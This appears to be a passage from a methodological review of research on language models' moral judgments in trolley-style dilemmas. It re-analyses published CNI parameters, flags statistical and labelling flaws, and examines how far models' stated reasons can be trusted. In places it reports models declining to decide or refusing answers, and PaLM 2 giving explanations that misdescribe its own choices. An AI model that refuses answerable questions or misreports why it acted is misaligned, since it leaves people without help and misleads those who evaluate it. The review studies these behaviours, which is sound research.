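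The prohibited action with greater costs doesn't show the difference either, because its rate is 0.24 for both questions. The required actions do show it, with rates of 0.84 and 0.64 for the "acceptable" question and 0.76 and 0.56 for the "would you" question.

Whether language models follow the human pattern is unknown, so researchers should not combine answers to the two questions or compare a model's answers to one with people's answers to the other. The check for a "no" bias also works only with "would you" questions, because you can't both give the student the drug and withhold it, but you might find either acceptable.

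### Which "deontological" verdicts are weaker

These results most weaken verdicts based on a low sacrificial rate when the study used only one wording, in which "yes" means acting. When GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 refuse a sacrifice, they may be following a norm, preferring inaction or tending to answer "no", and there is direct evidence that the last two influence such models. The same goes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. A high D doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a preference for inaction and a habit of answering "no" both raise it.

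A high I estimated with the standard wording has the same problem. Even if a "do no harm" rule can make a preference for inaction deontological, the researcher first has to show that the preference persists when "no" means acting.

A high N is much safer to interpret. A "no" bias that is equally strong in all four conditions lowers N or leaves it unchanged, so it can't make a model look more sensitive to norms than it is. The main risk is that the researcher has counted refusals as inaction and the model refuses more often when the action is prohibited, which would inflate N.

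GPT-4o's rejection of the footbridge push is also hard to attribute to a "no" bias, because the model showed little sign of that bias in Cheung and colleagues' second study or in Lee and colleagues' scenarios. Researchers would still need the reversed footbridge case to distinguish sensitivity to the norm from a preference for inaction.

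## Models tested in all four conditions

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) tested three language models on dilemmas from all four conditions: Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B, Meta's Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wu and Deng do not say which size of DeepSeek-R1 they used, and models with that name range from 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights.

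The study used Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski's set of 12 scenarios, each in four versions, for a total of 48 dilemmas. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no" and a certainty rating from 1 to 7, with no explanation. "Yes" always meant accepting the action. The prompt also included a sentence stating either that nobody could observe the model's decision or that two people could.

Each model answered every dilemma ten times at a temperature of zero. At that setting a model picks the likeliest next word each time, so it tends to repeat itself. These are the rates of accepting the action when nobody was observing, with the published parameters:

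| Model | Prohibited, greater benefits | Prohibited, greater costs | Required, greater benefits | Required, greater costs | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.052 | 0.607 | 0.820 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.750 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.211 |

### A high sacrificial rate with a C of zero

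Whether an action did more good than harm made little difference to DeepSeek-R1's answers. It accepted two thirds of the sacrifices, but also 58.3% of the prohibited actions that did more harm than good. In a study of sacrificial dilemmas alone, it would look utilitarian and the other models would look deontological.

Readers can recalculate the published parameters from the four rates. Going from greater costs to greater benefits raises DeepSeek-R1's rate by 0.083 when the action is prohibited and lowers it by 0.167 when the action is required. The average change is −0.042. C is a probability and cannot be negative, so the best available value is 0.

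With C at 0, the model has to predict the same rate of action for both prohibited-action conditions, and the best-fitting value is their average, 0.625. For the required-action conditions, it is 0.833. N is the difference, 0.208. The share of responses not determined by norms is therefore 0.792. Action accounts for 0.625 out of that 0.792, or 79%, and I is the remaining proportion, 0.211. All three values match Wu and Deng's.

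In the fitted model, all of DeepSeek-R1's sacrificial choices come from a readiness to act. Its I of 0.211 is far below the human group averages, which range from 0.44 to 0.62.

The model's apparent readiness to act may just be a habit of answering "yes". It answered "yes" to 35 of the 48 dilemmas, and Wu and Deng used only one wording, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Baron and Goodwin would also call many of its answers perverse, because they went against both consequences and norms. The model accepted 7 of the 12 actions that both opposed and rejected 3 of the 12 that both favoured. These make up 42% of its answers in those two conditions, compared with about 30% for the people in the first CNI experiment. Some of them may come from misreading the stories, which Wu and Deng did not check for.

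### A perfect record of refusal

Qwen-1.5-14B accepted no sacrifices, so process dissociation would give it a D of 1, the highest possible "deontological" score. But it accepted actions required by a norm only half the time, whereas a respondent guided entirely by norms would have accepted all of them.

The CNI model accounts for this with an N of 0.5 and an I of 1. Half of Qwen's refusals to make the sacrifice come from the norm and half from a preference for inaction, so counting them all as respect for norms overstates that respect by a factor of two. The norm's share could be higher if Qwen is biased toward answering "no" or if the duties in the required-action stories are weaker than the prohibitions.

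Llama3-8B refused almost as consistently, but it accepted two thirds of the required actions, so its N is higher and its I is lower. In its fitted model, norms produce about 65% of the refusals to sacrifice.

The certainty ratings do not suggest that Qwen was following a firm rule or found the prohibitions especially clear. It rejected every prohibited action, but its average certainty was only 3.97 when the benefits were greater and 3.15 when the costs were greater. It reported more certainty about required actions (4.92 and 5.14), although its answers to those were split. However, a model's rating of its own certainty is weak evidence.

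The paper also appears to contain a printing error that swaps two of Qwen's confidence intervals. It gives N as 0.500 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.871 to 1.13, and I as 1 with an interval of 0.429 to 0.571. Each estimate lies outside its own interval but inside the other's. The row for observed decisions has the same problem. Another row, for a setting in which Qwen produced identical rates, gives the same two estimates with the intervals the right way round.

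### Ten copies of the same answer

Under the CNI model, DeepSeek-R1's two benefits-minus-costs differences should be equal, but they have opposite signs. Whether this counts as a failure of the CNI model depends on the actual number of answers.

Each condition has 12 dilemmas and ten repeats, or 120 answers. The following values of G², which are not in the paper, come from the published rates. They treat either all 120 answers or only the 12 dilemmas as independent:

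| Model | Difference for prohibited actions | Difference for required actions | G² with 120 answers | G² with 12 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 | −0.167 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.008 | 0.167 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.083 | −0.167 | 14.2 | 1.4 |

The usual threshold is 3.84, but this is only approximate when a parameter is at its limit, as C is for two of the three language models. The CNI model fails the test for all three language models with 120 answers per condition and passes for all three with 12.

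The rates suggest that 12 is the right number. DeepSeek-R1's are exactly 8/12, 7/12, 9/12 and 11/12, as they would be if it gave the same answer to a dilemma all ten times. Across the three models, with and without observers, 23 of the 24 rates are exact twelfths. The exception is Llama's 0.092, which is 11 answers out of 120. If the answers had varied between repeats, only about one rate in ten would have been an exact twelfth, apart from rates at or near 0 and 1.

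Wu and Deng included repeats to reduce the effect of unstable responses, but the answers were stable, so the repeats added almost no information. Repeats also cannot show how a model would answer a story outside the twelve tested.

Passing the test with 12 answers is also weak evidence that the CNI model fits, because a test with so little data would detect only the largest mismatches. The measure *w*, which does not depend on the number of answers, is 0.17 for DeepSeek-R1, ten times the value in Ng and colleagues' first experiment with people. The CNI model may describe DeepSeek-R1 badly, but there are too few answers to establish that.

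Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphized Alignment of Large Language Models and Its Impact on Moral Judgment*, handled the same problem better. They held 6,480 separate conversations with three models, but averaged the answers to each dilemma and used the 60 dilemmas as their observations, so repeated answers did not inflate the sample size. All the dilemmas are sacrificial, so the study cannot separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction.

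### What happens to the significance claims

Wu and Deng treated the repeats as independent. Their confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's N, from 0.131 to 0.286, is about as wide as 480 independent answers would make it. If only 48 of the answers count, the intervals should be wider by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. Applying this to the published intervals, after swapping Qwen's back and cutting off impossible values, gives:

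| Model | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0 to 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.59 to 1 |
| Llama3-8B | 0 to 0.26 | 0.36 to 0.85 | 0.55 to 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

This correction is rough because it ignores that the same 12 stories appear in every condition and uses symmetrical intervals, which are unreliable for estimates at 0 or 1. Resampling whole stories would be better, but the table still reflects the uncertainty much more accurately than the published intervals do.

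Wu and Deng conclude that all three models are significantly sensitive to norms rather than to consequences. The part about norms holds for Qwen and Llama but is uncertain for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's answers in the unobserved setting are even compatible with a model that answers "yes" to about 73% of dilemmas of every kind. A test of that possibility gives a G² of 4.1, below the threshold of 7.81 for a comparison of four rates. However, DeepSeek-R1's N was positive in all four of the study's settings, from 0.208 to 0.316. I would be inclined to read that as a weak effect of norms if the settings were not built on the same 12 stories.

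The models' sensitivity to consequences (C) can safely be described as low, but not as zero. None of the models showed a clear sensitivity, but all three intervals for C include the 0.12 to 0.24 found in groups of people, so the study cannot establish that the models are less sensitive to consequences than people are. DeepSeek-R1's C also ranged from 0 with no observers to 0.111 with two.

Wu and Deng also support their conclusion by pointing out that C is lower than the other two parameters. Comparing C with I makes no sense, because an I of 0.5 means no preference between action and inaction, and an I of 0.2 means a strong preference for action. How C compares with N depends partly on the order of the forks. For Llama, putting norms first would raise C from 0.05 to about 0.12 and lower N from 0.61 to about 0.58.

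Each condition has only 12 stories, so each story accounts for 8 percentage points of that condition's result. Consequences changed DeepSeek-R1's answers about prohibited actions by only that amount. One of the stories is the abduction dilemma, which Gawronski and colleagues recommended dropping.

### Being watched, and deciding in pairs

The claims about social influence weaken most when each dilemma counts only once. Wu and Deng infer that Qwen respects norms less when people are watching from a fall in its N from 0.500 to 0.333. That fall corresponds to accepting 12 of the 24 required actions without observers and 8 with them. Holding N equal across the two settings raises G² by 13.8 if all the repeats count, which is strong evidence of a difference, but by only 1.4 if each dilemma counts once.

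Because the dilemmas were the same, comparing Qwen's answers to each one would be a more sensitive test. But even if the only changes were four dilemmas that went from "yes" to "no", four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Qwen answered those dilemmas differently, but there is little reason to expect the same shift in other stories.

The study also paired two copies of a model. In the "parallel" setting, each copy answered alone and then learned the other's answer. In the "collaborative" setting, they had to answer again until they agreed. Wu and Deng report that collaboration lowered both N and I in Qwen. The fall in I, from 1 to 0.947, comes from one dilemma in which the pair accepted a prohibited action whose harms outweighed its benefits.

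For DeepSeek-R1, they report that collaboration reduced acceptance of required actions, with an F statistic of 10.4. F compares the difference between settings with the variation inside them, and chance alone would produce a value near 1. Treating the repeats as copies lowers F to about 1 for this result, and from 8.5 to about 0.8 for the effect of observation on Qwen. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* provides better evidence on groups because it studies group discussion directly.

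### The same sacrificial rate from opposite causes

A stronger contrast comes from Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI "possesses" personality*. They had GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, play characters with various moral traits, and compared the answers with those of 370 people. Their average scores were:

| Respondent | Consequences | Norms | Overall action | "Utilitarian tendency" |
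|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, good traits varied | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, evil traits varied | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ERNIE 4.0, good traits varied | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| ERNIE 4.0, evil traits varied | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The scores behave like the plain differences in Liu and Liao's CAN algorithm. They are not CNI probabilities, because one of the norm scores is negative. If they are plain differences, the sacrificial rate should be close to the overall rate of action plus half the consequence score minus half the norm score. For GPT-4 with evil traits, this gives 0.51 + 0.10 + 0.105, or about 0.71, which matches the reported utilitarian tendency. For the other four rows, the formula is within 0.02 of the reported value.

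On that reading, the scores are enough to recover the four rates of action, apart from rounding:

| Respondent | Prohibited, greater benefits | Prohibited, greater costs | Required, greater benefits | Required, greater costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, evil traits varied | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| ERNIE 4.0, good traits varied | 0.67 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

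GPT-4 and ERNIE make the sacrificial choice about equally often here, but calling both models utilitarian would hide differences in how they respond in the other conditions. ERNIE almost never accepts a prohibited action that does more harm than good, while GPT-4 accepts half of such actions. GPT-4's characters are also less likely to act when a norm requires the action than when a norm prohibits it.

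The prompts for the "evil" characters set cruelty, falseness, slander and disloyalty to high or low in balanced combinations, so about half of the characters were low in each trait. Across all the characters, Jiao and colleagues found that crueller ones had much lower norm scores (a correlation of −0.61), while cruelty had little relation to the consequence scores (0.10). The utilitarian tendency had a correlation of −0.96 with the norm score and only 0.25 with the consequence score. This difference is partly arithmetic, because the norm scores varied far more, but the overall pattern closely resembles the human findings on psychopathy.

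ERNIE's answers barely depended on its character traits. Its consequence score was 0.62 with one set and 0.63 with the other, several times the human average. This is good evidence that its answers depend on costs and benefits, at least in these stories.

ERNIE does respond to norms. Dividing its norm score of 0.36 by 1 − 0.62 converts it to the CNI model's scale and gives an N of about 0.95. If the first fork were norms instead of consequences, the same answers would give an N of 0.36 and a C of about 0.97. Hardly any of ERNIE's answers go against both consequences and norms, so the order of the forks determines which of the two seems stronger, and the inaction parameter, I, cannot be estimated. This is the difficulty in Baron and Goodwin's screening example, occurring here in a real language model.

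Jiao and colleagues treated each run as a participant when they compared 208 runs per set of characters with 370 people. The standard deviation of the consequence score was only 0.07 across ERNIE's runs, compared with 0.17 across people. As with Wu and Deng's repeats, this narrow spread makes the averages look more certain than they would be with a different set of stories. Every score comes from a model playing a character, so we can't infer from them how GPT-4 or ERNIE would answer without one.

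### One hospital director, four decisions

The smallest possible test in all four conditions appears in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, which Elyas Barabadi and colleagues published in January 2026. Most of their 12 scenarios have no matching versions, but four form a complete set. You direct a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic, and your own son is severely ill. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet answered as follows, next to the answers of Persian speakers in an earlier study by the same group:

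| Condition | Decision | ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action with greater benefits | Take your son off a ventilator, killing him, to save five patients | Yes | Yes | 55.5% yes |
| Prohibited action with greater costs | Take him off it to spare five patients painful lung inflammation | No | No | Mostly no |
| Required action with greater benefits | Transfer him to save his life, though nurses may catch a virus that will not kill them | Yes | No | Mostly yes |
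| Required action with greater costs | Transfer him, though nurses with medical conditions may catch it and die | No | No | 47% yes |

Both models agreed to the sacrifice, so a researcher who had asked only that question would have put them in the same category. Both changed their answer when the benefit shrank from five lives to relief from pain, which rules out a willingness to remove the son regardless of the reason.

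In these four decisions, ChatGPT said "yes" twice and "no" twice, the same answers as a respondent who judged only by consequences would give. Barabadi and colleagues conclude from the full set of scenarios that both models alternate between utilitarian and deontological judgments depending on the context, but such alternation isn't needed to explain ChatGPT's changes of answer here.

Claude refused the transfer even when the nurses would survive. Barabadi and colleagues call this a deontological decision, although Claude cited public health as its reason. Under the CNI model, the deontological answer would have been to transfer the son, because the norm requires saving him. In the story as written, the consequences also favour the transfer. The label seems to come from the habit of equating inaction with deontology.

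Claude's refusal may have been a response to a consequence the story leaves out, the spread of infection beyond the nurses. It may instead have come from a preference for inaction or a tendency to answer "no". The first explanation fits the reason Claude gave, but one answer isn't enough to tell which is correct.

### Why four answers are not enough

ChatGPT's four answers are too few to estimate the parameters reliably. The rates would be 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gives a C of 1 and leaves N and I undetermined. But a respondent who tossed a coin for each decision would produce the same pattern one time in 16, so by the usual standard of one in 20 we could not rule out a C of zero.

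People with ordinary values would also give the answers of a perfect consequentialist fairly often. If their answers are independent and follow the rates that the CNI model predicts for Lu and colleagues' 127 participants, the chance is 0.48 × 0.64 × 0.70 × 0.42, or about 9%.

Claude's answers do not fit any single path through the tree. Consequences change its answer when the action is prohibited but not when it is required, so the two estimates of C are 1 and 0. Repeating the four questions more times would show whether Claude's answers are stable, but finding out whether they reflect a general sensitivity to consequences or norms would require more stories.

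In another scenario in the same study, a hospital director again considers taking a young man off a ventilator to save five COVID-19 patients, but this time the man is not the director's son, and a third option is to reduce his oxygen supply. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT rated removing him at 2 and Claude rated it at 4. So ChatGPT accepted sacrificing a son but strongly disapproved of sacrificing a stranger. The extra option and the rating scale may explain the difference, but the two answers are a poor basis for attributing a general moral outlook to ChatGPT.

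The answers also vary between versions. Barabadi and colleagues report agreement of 82.4% (14 of 17 choices) between ChatGPT 4 and 5, and of 70.6% (12 of 17) between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. ChatGPT would no longer look like a perfect consequentialist if even one of its four hospital answers changed.

### Which models the evidence covers

The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0 are the oldest. Qwen-1.5-14B and Llama3-8B, which have the most conventional CNI estimates, are small models from early 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025.

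A study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues in *Ethics & Behavior* adds GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to the models tested. According to Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, the researchers used the CNI model to score 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, along with the answers of 404 people. The study examines how dark and light personality traits shape moral judgment, so, like Jiao and colleagues' work, it mainly concerns models playing characters.

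Tests of more recent models tend to use other measures. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a benchmark that ranks recent Claude models as the most deontological and xAI's Grok 4.2 as the most consequentialist of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle. That figure helps show what Claude will refuse, but it doesn't separate respect for the principle from a general readiness to refuse, because either would lower it.

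## Claims based only on dilemmas where sacrifice saves more people

Most studies that call a language model utilitarian or deontological do not test all four conditions. They ask whether the model would let some people die to save a larger number, and the rate at which it says yes sets an upper limit on C but not a lower limit. Some of these studies provide further evidence because they also varied the numbers, instructions or wording, or asked the models for reasons.

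### A score that rewards intervening

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) wanted to know whether courts could trust a language model to decide hard cases as the law requires. They gave 41 short stories to three OpenAI models and asked each model to choose between intervening and doing nothing. Many of the stories come from a trolley game on the website neal.fun, and others from experiments by the legal scholar John Mikhail.

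With no further instruction, GPT-4 intervened 79% of the time, o3-mini 76% and GPT-3.5 54%, compared with an average of 52% for people. Engel and colleagues conclude that GPT is "substantially more utilitarian than human subjects" and that GPT-4 is "outright utilitarian".

They define a utilitarian choice as sacrificing a smaller number of lives for a larger number, but their score counts every intervention as utilitarian. In four of the stories, intervening does more harm than good. In one of these, the choice is whether to kill five strangers to save your best friend. In seven others, intervening saves lives and nobody dies. For example, you can save a man by accepting a late Amazon package, which almost any moral view would recommend. A model that always saved the most lives could score at most 90%, while a model that always intervened would score 100%.

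The mixture is a problem for the score, but the study may already contain the data to test its claim. In one story, Hank can turn a train away from five men and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another with almost the same wording, Steve can turn a train away from one man and kill five. A model's rate for Hank minus its rate for Steve would estimate C. In a third story, Paul can save five men by turning the train onto an empty track, which is a required action with greater benefits.

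These three conditions would be enough for rough estimates of C, N and I. The only missing condition is one where a norm requires an action that does more harm than good. But Engel and colleagues pool results across the stories and give exact rates for each model only in the switch, footbridge and transplant cases.

GPT-4's answers to the footbridge dilemma fit badly with the label "outright utilitarian". It always diverted the trolley in the switch case, but it agreed to push the man off the footbridge only about 6% of the time. It chose to do nothing 44% of the time and declined to decide the other 50%. Excluding the abstentions, it chose to push him in only 13% of its answers, so C can't be much above 0.13 in that dilemma.

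Limits like this depend on the prompt's wording. Himmelreich found that o3-mini endorsed the push 2% of the time when the prompt only named the footbridge problem and 71% of the time when it described the scene. Many responses to the shorter prompt were refusals. The upper limit on o3-mini's C is therefore 0.02 with the shorter prompt and 0.71 with the longer one.

We can't tell whether GPT-4 is outright utilitarian across the 41 stories as a whole. If "outright utilitarian" means utilitarian in every dilemma, GPT-4's footbridge answers contradict the claim.

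The comparison with people is also undetermined. GPT-3.5's rate of 54% looks very similar to that of people, but it includes abstentions, 24% of the model's responses, as decisions to do nothing. Without abstentions, the model's rate is 70%.

The human figures are also uneven in quality. The footbridge figure comes from two people. In another case, only 30% of 20 participants said they would turn the train onto Paul's empty track, which is so low that they may have been answering a different kind of question. GPT-4 and o3-mini intervened more often than the human benchmark, but that could reflect greater sensitivity to consequences, less sensitivity to norms or a weaker preference for inaction.

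### What obedience to an instruction shows

Engel and colleagues then repeated the stories with three different instructions. The deontological one made human dignity the guiding factor, ruled out treating anyone as a mere means and told the model that the number of lives saved should not be relevant. The balancing instruction allowed the model to weigh dignity against lives, and the utilitarian one told it to save as many lives as possible. These are the rates of intervention, with most of the GPT-3.5 column worked out from the pooled results:

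| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Deontological | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Balancing | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

GPT-3.5's rates are low mostly because it often declined to decide, 69% of the time under the deontological instruction and 80% under the balancing one. Engel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 "essentially ignores" the deontological instruction, while o3-mini "faithfully implements" it.

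These results do not show whether o3-mini is more sensitive to norms than GPT-4, because Engel and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the stories the same. Measuring sensitivity to norms (N) requires changing the norm in the story while keeping the prompt the same. A model whose answers depend little on norms by default may still apply one when instructed to, and a model whose answers depend strongly on norms may not follow an instruction to adopt a different one.

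The fall in o3-mini's rate could also come from a change in any of the three parameters. The instruction states that numbers should not matter, which implies a lower C, and that nobody is a mere means, which implies a higher N. Nothing in it implies a higher I, but o3-mini's answers under this instruction suggest a strong preference for inaction.

o3-mini answered each story 25 times, so 175 of its 1,025 answers concern the seven stories in which intervening saves lives and nobody dies. Respect for dignity gives no reason to stand by in any of them. But o3-mini intervened in only 13.4% of all its answers, or 137, so it must have left people to die in at least 38 of the 175 (22%). Norms can't explain those 38 answers, although misreadings might explain some. "Faithfully implements" should be narrowed to the claim that the instruction made o3-mini much less willing to act.

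The instruction did affect GPT-4's answers in the footbridge case, where it went from abstaining half the time to always refusing to push the man. In the switch case, it still diverted the trolley every time. This is hard to reconcile with an instruction to disregard the number of lives, although diverting the trolley does not use the man on the side track as a means.

The transplant case is harder to interpret. A surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy one for her organs. GPT-4 chose to intervene almost every time under every instruction, which Engel and colleagues take as more evidence that it is insensitive to norms. But the printed story ends with the statement that if you pull the lever, the surgeon "will do nothing". If GPT-4's prompt included that sentence and it answered according to the literal meaning, intervening meant sparing the healthy patient.

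o3-mini seems to have read the story the other way round. It always intervened when told to be utilitarian and never when told to be deontological, which makes sense only if intervening meant taking the organs. The rates for this case are therefore poor evidence about either model.

A court may care more about whether a model follows instructions than about its default outlook, and the study shows large differences in obedience. Researchers would have to test an instruction in all four conditions to find out whether it raises N.

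### Choosing who dies when someone must

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that has collected more than 40 million human judgments about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group or another, such as its passengers or the pedestrians ahead, and the participant decides which.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) turned the Moral Machine pictures into text and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 up to 50,000 scenarios each. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models.

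Both studies score each preference by how much a feature of a group changes its chance of survival. For group size, 1 means that the model always saves the larger group, 0 that size makes no difference and −1 that it always saves the smaller group. These are some of the scores from the larger study:

| Respondent | Preference for saving more people |
|---|---|
| People | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| o1-mini | About 1.0 |
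| GPT-4 | Above 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 |
| Gemini models | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| PaLM 2 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | −0.4 |

bin Ahmad and Takemoto say that the models put extreme emphasis on saving lives, "reflecting a strong utilitarian bias that exceeds typical human preferences".

This is better evidence than a sacrificial rate in one respect, because the group sizes vary and a high score therefore shows that the answers depend on how many people are in each group. But somebody dies whichever option the model chooses, so saving the larger group does not require breaking a norm that the other option would respect.

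Foot's tram driver is in the same position, and Foot thought he should steer towards the one man even though she was defending strict duties against harming people. A model whose verdicts all matched hers could score 1 on group size and still reject pushing someone off a bridge to save others.

GPT-4 seems to combine sensitivity to consequences with sensitivity to norms. It almost always saved the larger group, but it chose to push the man off the footbridge only about 6% of the time in the Bonn study by Engel and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 0.7 on group size and never endorsed the push in Himmelreich's tests.

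Comparing a model's score with the human score also needs care, because the human score is an average over people who disagree. If 80% of people always saved the larger group and 20% always saved the smaller one, the human score would be 0.6. A model that scored 0.9 might be no more extreme than a typical member of that majority.

### Swerving, staying and the order of the options

The Moral Machine could in principle provide evidence about a preference for inaction, because saving a group sometimes requires the car to swerve and sometimes only to continue. Takemoto included the preference for inaction as one of nine preferences. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a serious flaw in how his program generated the scenarios.

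Roughly 25,000 scenarios contrasted swerving with staying on course, and in all of them each option had the same label. In Takemoto's example, "Case 1" is to continue and "Case 2" is to swerve. A model that tended to choose the second label would therefore appear to prefer action. The program varied the car's course, but not in a way that separates a preference for inaction from a preference for a label.

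Group size had a weaker version of the same problem. Choosing "Case 1" favoured the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios that tested size, or 75%. A model that always answered "Case 1" would thus score about 0.5, close to the human figure, while one that always answered "Case 2" would score about −0.5.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto say that they followed the earlier method. If their program had the same flaw, a liking for one label could account for the negative scores of PaLM 2, Llama-3.1-8B and the small Gemma models. It could not produce GPT-4's score of more than 0.9.

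Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with balanced labels. Several larger models, including GPT-4, still had consistent preferences, but it was hard to conclude that the models preferred either swerving or staying. The published scores also average the effect of group size over swerving and staying. It would be more informative to report whether a model saves the larger group as often when that requires swerving as when it requires staying. Even then, deciding what a car should do is quite different from deciding to push somebody yourself.

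Oh and Demberg also reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. They swapped the order of the options, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", changed the punctuation and made other small edits. Then they tested the models on cases with an obvious right answer, in which one option kills a group of people and the other spares them. The table gives averages over the different prompts:

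| Model | Dilemma answers changed, "Case" labels | Dilemma answers changed, letter labels | Obvious cases correct, "Case" labels | Obvious cases correct, letter labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 58% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 41% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 42% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 25% | 99% | 94% |

When the options were labelled with letters, Llama-2-7B did no better than chance even at choosing between killing people and sparing them. Its answers to dilemmas in that format are therefore no evidence of its moral preferences. Llama-3.1-70B could do the task, since it chose to spare people 99% of the time with the original labels.

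Like the conditions in which consequences and norms agree, the obvious cases show how often a model gives an answer that no moral view supports. Any study of sacrificial dilemmas could include a few obvious cases.

Oh and Demberg conclude that large models understand the format but "fail with respect to moral reasoning". This conclusion is too strong. A model with no preference between saving a man and saving a woman must still choose one, so it would not be surprising if its choice depended on the option's label.

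Their results for separate features support this reading. For each feature, they compared a model's answers to three versions of a prompt and counted a change unless all three agreed. Guessing would produce a change 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 70% of the cases that differed only in gender, which is close to guessing. It did so in 22% of the cases that differed only in the number of people and 16% of those that differed only in species. Nearly half of the changes for number of people came from a format that printed option B before option A.

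The claim of a strong utilitarian bias is therefore too broad. When people will die either way, the number of people does affect the answers of GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B and some other large models. But their answers to the Moral Machine are not evidence that they would break a norm to save more people. For many of the small models, it is unclear whether numbers affect the answers at all.

### What stated reasons can add

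Researchers can also ask a model why it chose as it did. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* did this with 640 trolley problems, 85 models and 425,600 responses. In each problem, a self-driving car is about to kill one of two groups, and the model is asked which group the car should save. The groups have one to five members and differ in age, gender, fitness or social status. The car has no default course, so the choices can't show whether a model prefers inaction.

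Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, half of them consequentialist and half deontological. The study's score is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 to 1. Some prompts asked for reasons before the answer and others for an answer first:

| | Reasons first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological reasons | 0.05 | 0.23 |
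| Saved the larger group | 79% | 64% |

According to the abstract, reasoning before the answer tends "to favor deontological principles", while explanations given afterwards shift towards consequentialist ones. The data show this shift, but the average score is 0.05, slightly on the consequentialist side, even when the reasoning comes first. That score was negative (deontological) for dilemmas about gender and social status and strongly positive for those about age. The data therefore contradict the general claim that reasoning before the answer favours deontology, at least for the average model.

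The models also saved the larger group more often in the setting where their reasons were less consequentialist. The mismatch is greater in some individual models. An early version of Instella-3B, a small model from AMD, gave mainly consequentialist reasons (a score of 0.26) but saved the larger group only half the time, as guessing would. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave slightly more deontological than consequentialist reasons (−0.09) but saved the larger group 99% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the reason scores include dilemmas with groups of equal size, but stated reasons are still a poor guide to how much a model's choices depend on the number of people in each group.

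The study adds to the confusion by classifying moral equality as a deontological reason, although utilitarians also count everyone's welfare equally. If each life matters equally, it is natural to save five people rather than one. Models that cited moral equality more often did save the larger group more often.

The reasons a model gives can also misdescribe its choice. Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain some of its decisions in the Moral Machine. It often replied that fewer people would die, even when the groups were the same size or it had saved the smaller one. A researcher who read only these explanations would have concluded that the model was consequentialist.

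Models can make mistakes like this before they answer as well as after. One model, asked to choose between saving five men and five homeless people, reasoned that the group with higher social standing might be marginally preferable, but then chose the homeless people.

There is still some reason to prefer explanations written before the answer, since they may have influenced it and later ones can't have. Across models, the reasons given before the answer were also more strongly related to how often a model saved the larger group than those given after it. But this is a comparison between models, so it does not show that a particular argument led to a particular choice.

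Stated reasons are most useful for finding misreadings and suggesting what to test next. For example, if a model refuses to push the man and cites the wrongness of killing, the reversed footbridge case can show whether it is only reluctant to interfere.

The same caution applies to labels that models give themselves. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five frontier models judged it permissible to pull the lever in the switch case and described their reasoning as utilitarian. Thomson, a deontologist, also judged it permissible. Calling the reasoning utilitarian implies that the models would change their answer if pulling the lever saved nobody, but the switch case alone can't test that.

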